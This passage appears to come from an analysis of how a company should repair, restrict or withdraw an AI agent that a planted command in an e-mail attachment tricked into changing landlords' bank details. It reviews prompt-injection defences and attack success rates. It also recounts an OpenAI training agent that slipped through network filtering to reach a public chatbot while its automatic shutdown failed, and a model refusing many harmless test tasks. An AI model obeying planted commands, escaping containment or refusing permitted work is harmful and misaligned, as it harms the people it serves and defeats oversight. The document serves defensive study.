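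Nguyen and colleagues compared these corrections with Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, two ready-made filters that check text for unsafe content. They used five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks. They picked tasks on which agents had failed often, so the starting rate is far above the average in their full benchmark:

| Correction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Strict instructions, repeated after each document | 14.3% |
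| Marking outside text | 25.7% |
| Rewriting outside text | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

Strict instructions cut successful attacks by about three quarters. Four of the five models faced the first three corrections on only seven of the ten tasks, so the comparison is slightly uneven. Strict instructions also raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate of completing the user's task by 42.4 percentage points, but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9. Rewriting outside text made two of the five models more likely to follow planted commands.

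Agents in these tests repaired programs and managed files, so they could safely ignore any request in a document. But the property manager's agent has to act on some requests, such as a tenant's request for a receipt. Strict instructions would probably either protect it less than they protected the tested agents or stop it from doing part of its job.

The weak results for Llama Guard and Qwen Guard do not condemn filters in general, because their makers designed them mainly for conversations. In 2025 Anthropic tested safeguards that it had built against prompt injection for its browser extension. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and could adapt as it went. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

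| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The earlier safeguards reduced the rate by 5% to 22%, and the improved ones by 80% to 86%. Improving the safeguards helped more than changing the model, since switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 without safeguards lowered the rate only from 13.8% to 8.0%. Anthropic still wrote that a rate of 1% "represents meaningful risk". All four models are now old. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that the newer Opus 5 followed planted commands in none of 129 browser scenarios.

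These safeguards are part of Anthropic's own browser extension, so a company that builds an agent on the same model should ask whether it gets them too. Filters also make mistakes, and one that blocked 1% of genuine messages would keep about 400 a month from the property manager's agent.

### Moving to a newer model

The closest most deployers can come to retraining an agent is upgrading to a newer model that the developer has trained. According to The Decoder, an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 5.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5. Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 5 that, in its tests of agent safety, the model improved most at resisting prompt injection.

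Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 reports 4.8% for the same Opus 5 after 15 attempts, more than twice the earlier figure. The attacks or the set-up presumably changed between the two cards. A company that wants to know whether an upgrade helps should run the old and new models through the same test, because figures from two documents may not be comparable.

An upgrade can improve one kind of resistance and weaken another. Although the model behind Fable 5.1 has low rates on Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic found that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. That matters to the property manager because a thief who writes in the landlord's name is making such a claim.

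The company may also need to revise its existing instructions. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for customers, warns that this model behaves differently from earlier ones, and the guide has sections on approval rules and on instructions written for older models. An approval rule that the old model followed reliably needs to be tested again on the new one.

The model itself costs little in this example. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If the model read 3,000 tokens and wrote 500 for each of the property manager's 40,000 monthly messages, the bill would be $1,760 a month.

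### Fine-tuning on attacks

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples the company chooses. A company can itself fine-tune an open model (one whose files the developer has published), or install one that someone else has already trained to resist planted commands. Nguyen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama models with this extra training, on 400 combinations of task and attack. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger one.

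Training an agent on more attacks does not necessarily make it safer. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack small open models and then trained the models on the attacks that had worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

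The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying the attack. They tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. Under whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection obeyed the attack in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that agents trained on the bigger collection came out "easier to hijack". The comparison is with the other trained agents, not with the model before training. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so both trained copies had probably improved.

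The evidence for the difference is weak. The two rates are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and if the copies were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four set-ups, but apart from this set-up, the results differed by only one or two tasks.

The proposed explanation, which is more useful to a deployer, is that an attack tool tends to reword an approach once it succeeds, so thousands of examples may teach a model to resist only a few approaches. He and colleagues measured how well each tool's collection of attacks accounted for unfamiliar ones as it grew, and neither collection improved much after the early stages. The property manager knows of only one attachment that worked, so its collection is even narrower. Training the agent on a thousand rewordings of that attachment could leave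 it vulnerable if the thief tries a different approach.

Fine-tuning also made the agents less useful. On 97 ordinary tasks with no attack, Qwen3-4B's completion rate fell from 61.9% to between 49.5% and 60.8%, depending on the data and the training method. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 40.2% to between 15.5% and 29.9%. One likely reason is that agents learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new approaches and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. According to Zorz, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after that training, slightly more than before.

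### Separating outside text from action

Cutting the agent's permissions works regardless of how the model interprets a planted command, but staff then have to do more of the work, such as the 200 monthly changes of bank details.

Software that keeps a powerful tool in place and judges each use of it is less dependable. Nguyen and colleagues tested a control based on Progent, a system that permits only the actions a task appears to need. Their agents worked through a command line, where the same command can serve a user or an attacker. The control did not measurably reduce successful attacks on any of five models, and the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. It also cut the task completion rate by 64% to 75% on three of the four models whose usefulness they measured.

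A more thorough redesign prevents any model that reads outside text from choosing the agent's actions. CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may use and in what order. Another model, which has no tools, reads the messages and extracts what the program needs, such as a name or a date. Ordinary software then runs the program. A command planted in a message cannot add an action to the program, although it can distort the extracted information.

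*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) shows that this protection can fail when several agents work together. One agent may include a stranger's text in a request to another, whose planning model then treats the text as an instruction. The paper's extension of the protection, multi-CaMeL, passes outside text between agents through a separate channel that the planning models cannot read.

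They tested five models, each on 949 combinations of task and attack. Without separation, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. Protecting each agent individually reduced this to 0.2%, and with multi-CaMeL no attack succeeded against any model. For each model, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.4%. GPT-4.1 followed planted commands in 36.1% of unprotected runs, but GPT-5.5 never did, so the test cannot show how much the redesign would help it.

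On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks with no attacks, protecting each agent individually lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Some of the loss arises because the planning model must write its program before anyone knows what the messages contain.

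Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a simplified version of CaMeL produced no measurable reduction in successful attacks. Their version added only a gate that checked the agent's commands against rules derived from the user's request. The same model still read the outside text and chose the commands. The two results are therefore compatible, and a buyer should ask a supplier that advertises this kind of protection whether the model that reads outside text also chooses the commands.

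Even the full design alone would not solve the property manager's problem. If the program includes a step that saves a landlord's new account number, the thief can supply the number as ordinary data without planting a command. CaMeL allows rules about where such data may go, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any. A suitable rule would hold every account number taken from a message until a clerk has called the landlord. The company needed this approval gate anyway.

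### What training achieves with staff

Employers often respond to e-mail fraud by training their staff. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested such training on about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. They ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months and randomly assigned employees to a control group or to groups that saw training material after clicking on a phishing link.

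Training lowered failures by only 1.7%. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual course were not significantly less likely to fail than those who had taken it long before. Which message employees received mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for the least effective message, while about 30% fell for the most effective.

Most employees spent less than a minute on the training material, so the study tested training as busy hospital staff receive it. Those who completed an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fail later. Part of that difference may arise because careful people are more likely to finish exercises.

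The result shows the weakness of any duty that a company can meet by training alone. The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act comes close to being such a duty. The property manager could give every clerk a course on planted commands and keep the attendance records, yet barely change the chance that a landlord loses money. In a negligence claim, the records would be evidence of effort, but the landlord would ask why the company relied on a course when a $12 telephone call would probably have stopped the payment.

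Correcting an agent's instructions may well achieve more than training staff, and the change can reach every copy of the agent at once. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it cut failures by about three quarters, a far larger effect than any in the hospital study, although the two studies measured different things. But a company that only rewrites the instructions still relies on the agent to follow them. If a quarter of the failures remain and each costs a landlord $18,000, the company has the same reason to add a call.

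### How many tests a repair needs

The property manager should first repeat the controlled replay on the repaired agent, using the attachment that caused the theft. Before the repair, the agent changed the bank details in 6 of 20 runs. If the repaired agent never changes them in 20 runs, the repair almost certainly had some effect, because an agent that still failed 30% of the time would produce 20 clean runs less than once in a thousand tries. But 20 clean runs are also consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, and they don't show how the agent would handle other attachments.

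Testing for a low failure rate takes many more trials. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, and it is roughly 3 divided by *n*. At a true rate of 2%, for instance, an agent would pass 150 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. The table also shows how many trials the company needs if one of them fails:

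| Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Failures a month at that limit, with 50 hostile messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | about 240 | 1 |
| 1% | 300 | about 475 | 1 every two months |
| 0.5% | 600 | about 950 | 1 every four months |

Passing fifty tests would be weak evidence that the repair had improved the agent, because an agent that still obeyed 2% of planted commands would pass all fifty about 36% of the time.

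The trials must also be independent. Suppose the company makes 600 runs by testing 30 attachments 20 times each. If each attachment either always works or never does, the company has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 10% instead of 0.5%. At the prices and message lengths above, 600 runs would cost about $26, so the main expense is writing attacks that differ in more than their wording. Whoever designs the repair should not see all the attacks beforehand, because it is easy to make an agent pass a known test.

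The company should test the whole system, including filters and permissions, and record which model handled each run. In Anthropic's products, a safety filter can pass a request meant for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, according to the Fable 5.1 card. A company that did not check which model responded might attribute one model's results to the other.

The test should also include genuine requests, since an agent that refused everything would never follow a malicious instruction. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the test environment resembled an attack. The property manager could replay 200 past requests from real landlords and count how many the repaired agent handles correctly.

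### Attackers who adapt

An upper limit of 0.5% applies only to attacks like those in the test. The calculation treats the test attacks as a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, but a thief can study the repaired agent and choose an attack the company did not test.

Tests of the same model can give very different results depending on the method. Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 1.4% in Anthropic's browser tests with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded against it 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Part of the difference arises because Anthropic reported the share of all attacks that worked, while the figures for ten and 100 attempts count a series as a success if any attack in it worked. But even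 the rate for one attempt was more than three times Anthropic's.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on where it works. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 coding attempts, which by the formula above would support an upper limit of 1.5% on the success rate, but VentureBeat reported that attacks often succeeded when the agent used a graphical screen. If a test omits one of the ways text reaches the agent, its results provide no limit for attacks by that route.

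Training against varied attacks narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against the small models that He and colleagues hardened with PIPETTE, but attackers that revised their attempts about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks.

The property manager should therefore add a second kind of test, in which a specialist or an automated attacker has a fixed number of attempts against a copy of the agent and can learn from each result. The company should record how many attempts the first success took. The repair has failed if it took three, but if it took 200, an amateur might give up or leave enough traces for the company to notice.

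A supplier that announces a fix should be able to provide the same information. If it says it tested against thousands of successful attacks, Zorz suggests asking how many of them were really the same attack. The deployer should also ask which version the supplier tested, with which safeguards, and whether the attackers could adapt.

### When a repair that leaves some failures is enough

No available fix guarantees that an agent will never follow an untrusted instruction. The company therefore has to weigh the remaining failures against the cost of preventing them, as it did when it set up its monitoring.

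Suppose the repair reduces the agent's failure rate from 2% to 0.5%. With 50 hostile messages a month and $18,000 at stake each time, the expected loss falls from $18,000 a month to $4,500. If clerks also call landlords about every change of bank details and stop 90% of the failures, $450 a month remains. On these figures, the company would not be negligent for declining another repair that cost $1,000 a month and protected only payments.

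The repair would not justify stopping the calls, which would cost $2,400 a month and still prevent $4,050 of expected losses. The calls stop paying for themselves when the failure rate falls below 0.3%, and the company would need about 1,000 independent trials without a failure to support a rate that low. Even those trials would not establish a limit on the failure rate against an attacker who adapts.

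Under the earlier assumptions about tenants' files, a failure rate of 0.5% would still leave an expected loss of $3,000 a month from large leaks. Limiting the agent to five files per task would reduce the expected loss from all leaks to at most $250 a month. A company that corrected only the model would struggle to explain why it had not also set such a limit.

No court has yet decided whether a repair to an agent was adequate. The second landlord would have a strong case if the company had only blocked the original attachment, or had rewritten the instructions and tested them a few times. The company would be in a much better position if it had found the cause, tested the repair against varied and adaptive attacks, kept the calls in place and written down why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever the developer replaced the model, because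 the earlier results came from an agent no longer in use.

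## Restricting, suspending or withdrawing the agent

Suppose the property manager has repaired its agent, and thieves then find another planted command that works. The company could try to repair the agent again, but it could also give the agent less to do or stop using it. If it does neither, a landlord who sues for negligence will ask why.

### Steps short of withdrawal

| Step | What changes at the property manager | What remains exposed |
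|---|---|---|
| Remove one power | Staff change landlords' bank details, and the agent cannot | Everything else the agent can do, such as sending documents |
| Require approval | The agent prepares each change, and a clerk confirms it by telephone | Changes that a clerk approves without checking |
| Limit sources | The agent reads only messages from addresses on file, without attachments | Commands from a landlord's hijacked e-mail account |
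| Suspend | The agent stops acting while the company investigates | Work that nobody is there to do |
| Withdraw | The company stops using the agent for good | The same weakness in whatever replaces it |

Removing one of the agent's powers is the most reliable restriction, because it doesn't depend on how the model reads a message or whether a clerk is paying attention. Limiting the sources the agent reads is easy but less reliable, because a message from a known address can contain a stranger's text, for example when a tenant forwards a plumber's invoice.

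The company should normally take the mildest step that deals with the failure, because its staff have to do whatever the agent no longer does. It should also write down in advance what will trigger each step, because once an agent has failed, the department that relies on it will usually find a reason to delay.

### What should trigger each step

If the agent obeys the same command again after a correction, the correction has failed, and the company should remove the power that the command exploited. A failure on a new command is harder to interpret. An agent that obeys 0.5% of planted commands has a 22% chance of failing at least once in a month with 50 hostile messages, so a single failure is consistent with the failure rate the company accepted after testing. The chance of two or more failures is under 3%, so after a second failure in the same month, the company should stop trusting the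 tested rate and remove the power.

When the cause of a failure is unknown, the company should restrict the agent more widely, because it cannot tell which power the agent will misuse next. OpenAI adopted a useful default in August 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its teams have 30 minutes to establish that an alert about a model is false, and must otherwise pause the training run or evaluation immediately. The property manager could set its deadline at four o'clock, when the rent goes out. If nobody can explain a wrongly changed account by then, the agent should lose every power to act, not only its access to bank details.

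When a failure would cause irreversible harm, the company should require approval or remove the power involved after one failure at the latest, without waiting for a pattern. A company cannot apply a rule such as "suspend after two failures" if it cannot detect the failures, so it should remove the access that allows them before anything goes wrong.

A company that is legally ordered to stop using an agent must comply. Data protection authorities in the EU can ban the processing of personal data, and Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to suspend some high-risk systems even without an order. In the United States, the FTC alleged in *FTC v. Rite Aid* (2023) that the pharmacy chain's facial recognition system had falsely matched customers with suspected shoplifters, and that the chain had not regularly tested or monitored the system's accuracy. The settlement barred Rite Aid from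 using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also required the chain to discontinue any later system of this kind whose risks it could not control.

### Reassignment and dismissal

A company's options for dealing with an agent resemble an employer's options for dealing with an unfit clerk. Taking away the agent's access to bank details, for example, is like moving the clerk to the post room.

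A company can suspend an AI agent on suspicion alone, because agents have no employment rights anywhere. It therefore cannot excuse a delay by citing duties to the agent. Employees' rights can slow an employer down. In Britain, an employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal if the employer had no fair reason or did not follow a reasonable procedure. Most American employers can dismiss staff at will, so the difference between employees and agents is smaller there.

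Suspending an agent also disrupts far more of the business than suspending a clerk. If a company suspends one of its five clerks, the other four can carry on, whereas suspending its agent stops every copy at once. That removes the danger, but it also leaves the mail unread.

A new agent may share the old one's weakness, though a new clerk probably would not. Two products from different suppliers can run on the same model, and attacks that succeed against one developer's model often succeed against another's, as those in Gray Swan's benchmark did. A company that replaces its agent with a similar one therefore already has notice of the danger and should give the new agent the tests the old one failed.

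### When the clerks have gone

Withdrawing the agent would leave the property manager with 40,000 messages a month and no payments clerks. Rent might go out late, and tenants' reports of broken boilers would go unread. The company could argue that stopping the agent would have harmed its clients more than keeping it running.

A company that has dismissed its clerks may well find it difficult to withdraw its agent at short notice. But the company created that difficulty itself if it didn't plan for the agent's absence, and a court could find that it was careless not to. The company's best reply is that keeping every clerk on the payroll in case the agent fails would use up the savings that made the agent worthwhile.

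The company needs much less than its old department, though. Most rent goes to accounts that have not changed, and ordinary software can pay them from the existing ledger without reading any mail. Staff would handle changes to bank details, and an automatic reply could give tenants an emergency telephone number. Most other mail could wait a few days. Reasonable care probably includes having a written procedure and a few people who know how to do this work. They should also practise for a day now and then with the agent switched off, so that they don't forget how.

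Financial regulators already require plans of this kind. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, payment firms and other financial businesses since January 2025. Article 28(8) requires them to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or harming the continuity and quality of its client services, and it must test its exit plans. British banks and payment firms must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each important service and be able to stay within it in severe but plausible circumstances. FINRA Rule 4370 requires American brokers to keep a written continuity plan reasonably designed to let them meet their obligations to customers.

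None of these rules requires a firm to keep people who can do the work by hand. A bank's exit plan could just name a second supplier, which is a poor fallback if that supplier's agent also obeys planted commands. The rules also would not normally cover a property manager. In the EU, Article 32 of the GDPR requires the company to be able to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident, but that duty covers its records, not its handling of rent. A landlord could still cite the financial rules as evidence of how careful businesses treat other people's money.

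### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research agent in training was supposed to use a stored copy of the web for a search task. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the company's network filtering and reached a public chatbot. The agent was trying to complete its own task and was not following a planted command.

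A company should test its shutdown mechanism on the working agent before it needs it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then did nothing. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, it should have stopped within half an hour of the alert unless staff had shown the alert to be false.

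OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Other runs presumably relied on the same assumption, so stopping only one would have left the others exposed to the same risk.

OpenAI said it would resume training only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had attacked the system again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. Training resumed on October 1, but not for the model that had reached the chatbot. TechSpot reports that OpenAI planned to replace that model's run with a new one. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models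 after agents probed US government sites*, adds that the company expects to have to pause again.

OpenAI itself decided whether it had met these conditions. In an earlier review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Reuters reports that they had not verified the company's fixes.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system of the same name that now stops the company's research models. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts output if Control Room goes down. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the stop acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher's own program includes a way to stop them.

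The property manager could achieve something similar by having its payment system reject the agent's login. But stopping by default is more disruptive for the property manager than for OpenAI, because a landlord may need the rent to pay a mortgage, whereas a training run can restart later without harming clients. The property manager can use such a switch freely only if it also has a fallback.

### Waymo's freeway pause

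Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, first paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, though passengers still depended on the cars. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported on July 30 that the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways after Waymo updated their software to better handle construction and emergency closures.

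On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department stressed that the pattern had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps.

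Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and it claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles. The DMV still restricted the cars in the setting where they kept failing, but let them continue driving on ordinary streets. If a property manager's agent ignores 98% of planted commands but still allows repeated thefts through changed bank details, the manager should expect a court to respond in much the same way.

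The order covers only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. That was sensible if the same software drives the cars there. To resume in California, Waymo must show that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no timetable. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported on November 28 that Waymo had recalled the cars after they entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and that its federal filing contained no final fix.

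Waymo's cars were not following untrusted instructions either, and road crews do not rearrange their cones to fool its latest software. Because thieves do adapt to a repaired agent, a record of improvement on past failures is weaker evidence for the property manager than it would be for Waymo.

### Working out the decision

If the thieves' new command works as often as the first one did before the repair, the agent will again obey 2% of hostile messages. If other thieves also copy the trick and the number of hostile messages rises from 50 to 200 a month, the agent would obey an average of four a month. At $18,000 each, the expected monthly loss would be $72,000, which is more than the $30,000 a month the company saves by using the agent instead of clerks.

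| Option | Saved by using the agent | Expected thefts | Cost of calls | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent change bank details alone | $30,000 | $72,000 | $0 | $42,000 lost |
| Call the landlord about each change | $30,000 | $7,200 | $2,400 | $20,400 gained |
| Withdraw the agent | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Leaving the agent unrestricted is clearly the worst choice. For payments, restricting the agent is better than withdrawing it. Once the calls are in place, withdrawal would give up the $30,000 to prevent at most another $7,200 of losses, and probably less, since clerks make mistakes too. On these figures, a court would be unlikely to find the company negligent for continuing to use the agent.

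This answer assumes that the calls stop 90% of the thefts. If they stopped less than about 62%, withdrawal would be better. If staff merely clicked "approve" and caught 13.6% of bad changes, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the company would lose about $62,000 a month. Withdrawal would also be better if the agent obeyed more than about 7.7% of the hostile messages, even if the calls worked as planned. The results from the company's first 50 hostile messages were consistent with a rate as high as 11%, so it should repeat the calculation each month with new figures.

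Calls to landlords do not help tenants. Under the earlier assumptions about large leaks, if the agent obeys four untrusted commands a month, the expected loss is $48,000, which is more than the agent saves. The company could limit the agent to five files per task and have staff check each new address before a document is sent. These measures would cost $480 a month and reduce the expected loss to about $400, for a total of about $880. If staff instead sent those 40 documents a month themselves, at $20 each, and the agent lost all access to tenants' files, the cost would be about the same, at $800.

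Removing the access is the better choice because the company can check whether it has worked. The $400 figure assumes that staff catch 90% of bad addresses, and the company may never discover the leaks they miss. The agent does not need passports to pay rent, and with both restrictions in place it would still save $19,600 a month after expected losses from theft.

### Whose losses count

A company that looked only at its own accounts might decide differently. If the management contract caps its liability at $5,000 for each theft, four thefts cost it $20,000 a month, and the unrestricted agent still leaves it $10,000 better off. The landlords lose the other $52,000. The company would therefore have a financial reason to keep an agent that does far more harm than good. Negligence law avoids this result because it counts the landlords' losses in full, as it does for monitoring.

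Adding everyone's gains and losses together has its own weakness, because it ignores who gains and who loses. With the calls in place the total is favourable, but the company saves $30,000 and the landlords lose $7,200 to theft. Learned Hand's formula would allow that, provided the company took every precaution worth its cost. Landlords might reasonably object that they never agreed to subsidise the company's savings, and the objection is stronger if the company is a fiduciary. The company could answer this by promising to reimburse every theft that gets past the calls. It could easily afford to, and could then judge from its own accounts when to withdraw the agent.

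### Returning the agent to service

A company that has suspended its agent should set the conditions for reinstating it before anyone starts repairing it. Otherwise the company may be tempted to accept whatever the repair achieves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any of the most advanced training runs. For the property manager, a few pages could be enough, covering what went wrong, what has changed, how the company tested the change and what would make it suspend the agent again.

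The tests should include every untrusted command the agent has followed so far. In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company used those failures to build new tests. The property manager's tests also need attackers who can adapt, as they would after any repair. Like OpenAI, the property manager has no regulator to satisfy, so it would be wise to have someone outside the company run this part. The property manager should then switch the agent off during ordinary work to confirm that the stop functions and that staff can make the day's payments.

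Waymo still tests its cars on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Similarly, the property manager's agent could prepare changes to bank details in a copy of the ledger while clerks make the real ones, and the company could compare the two. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, it should start with empty notes, because the old ones may still contain a planted command.

The company should restore powers one at a time, starting with those that can do the least harm. It can first let the agent sort mail, then draft replies, then prepare changes of bank details for a clerk to confirm. The agent's response to real attacks provides further evidence at each stage. If it ignored all 200 hostile messages it received in a month, that would support an upper limit of about 1.5% on its failure rate, and three such months would support 0.5%. These limits hold only if the messages are independent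 and the company can recognise them and detect failures.

Even a good record would not justify ending the calls. If the agent receives 200 hostile messages a month, the calls save at least as much as they cost as long as the agent obeys about 0.07% or more of those messages. To support a lower rate, the company would need roughly 4,000 independent trials without a failure. Access to tenants' files should stay off until the company has a dependable way to discover leaks, however well the agent performs in tests.

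A suspension also needs a deadline. If the company has not met the conditions for lifting it by then, it should withdraw the agent, cancel its credentials and close its account with the supplier. If the agent is only switched off, a manager with a backlog of work may decide that the repair is probably good enough and turn it back on.
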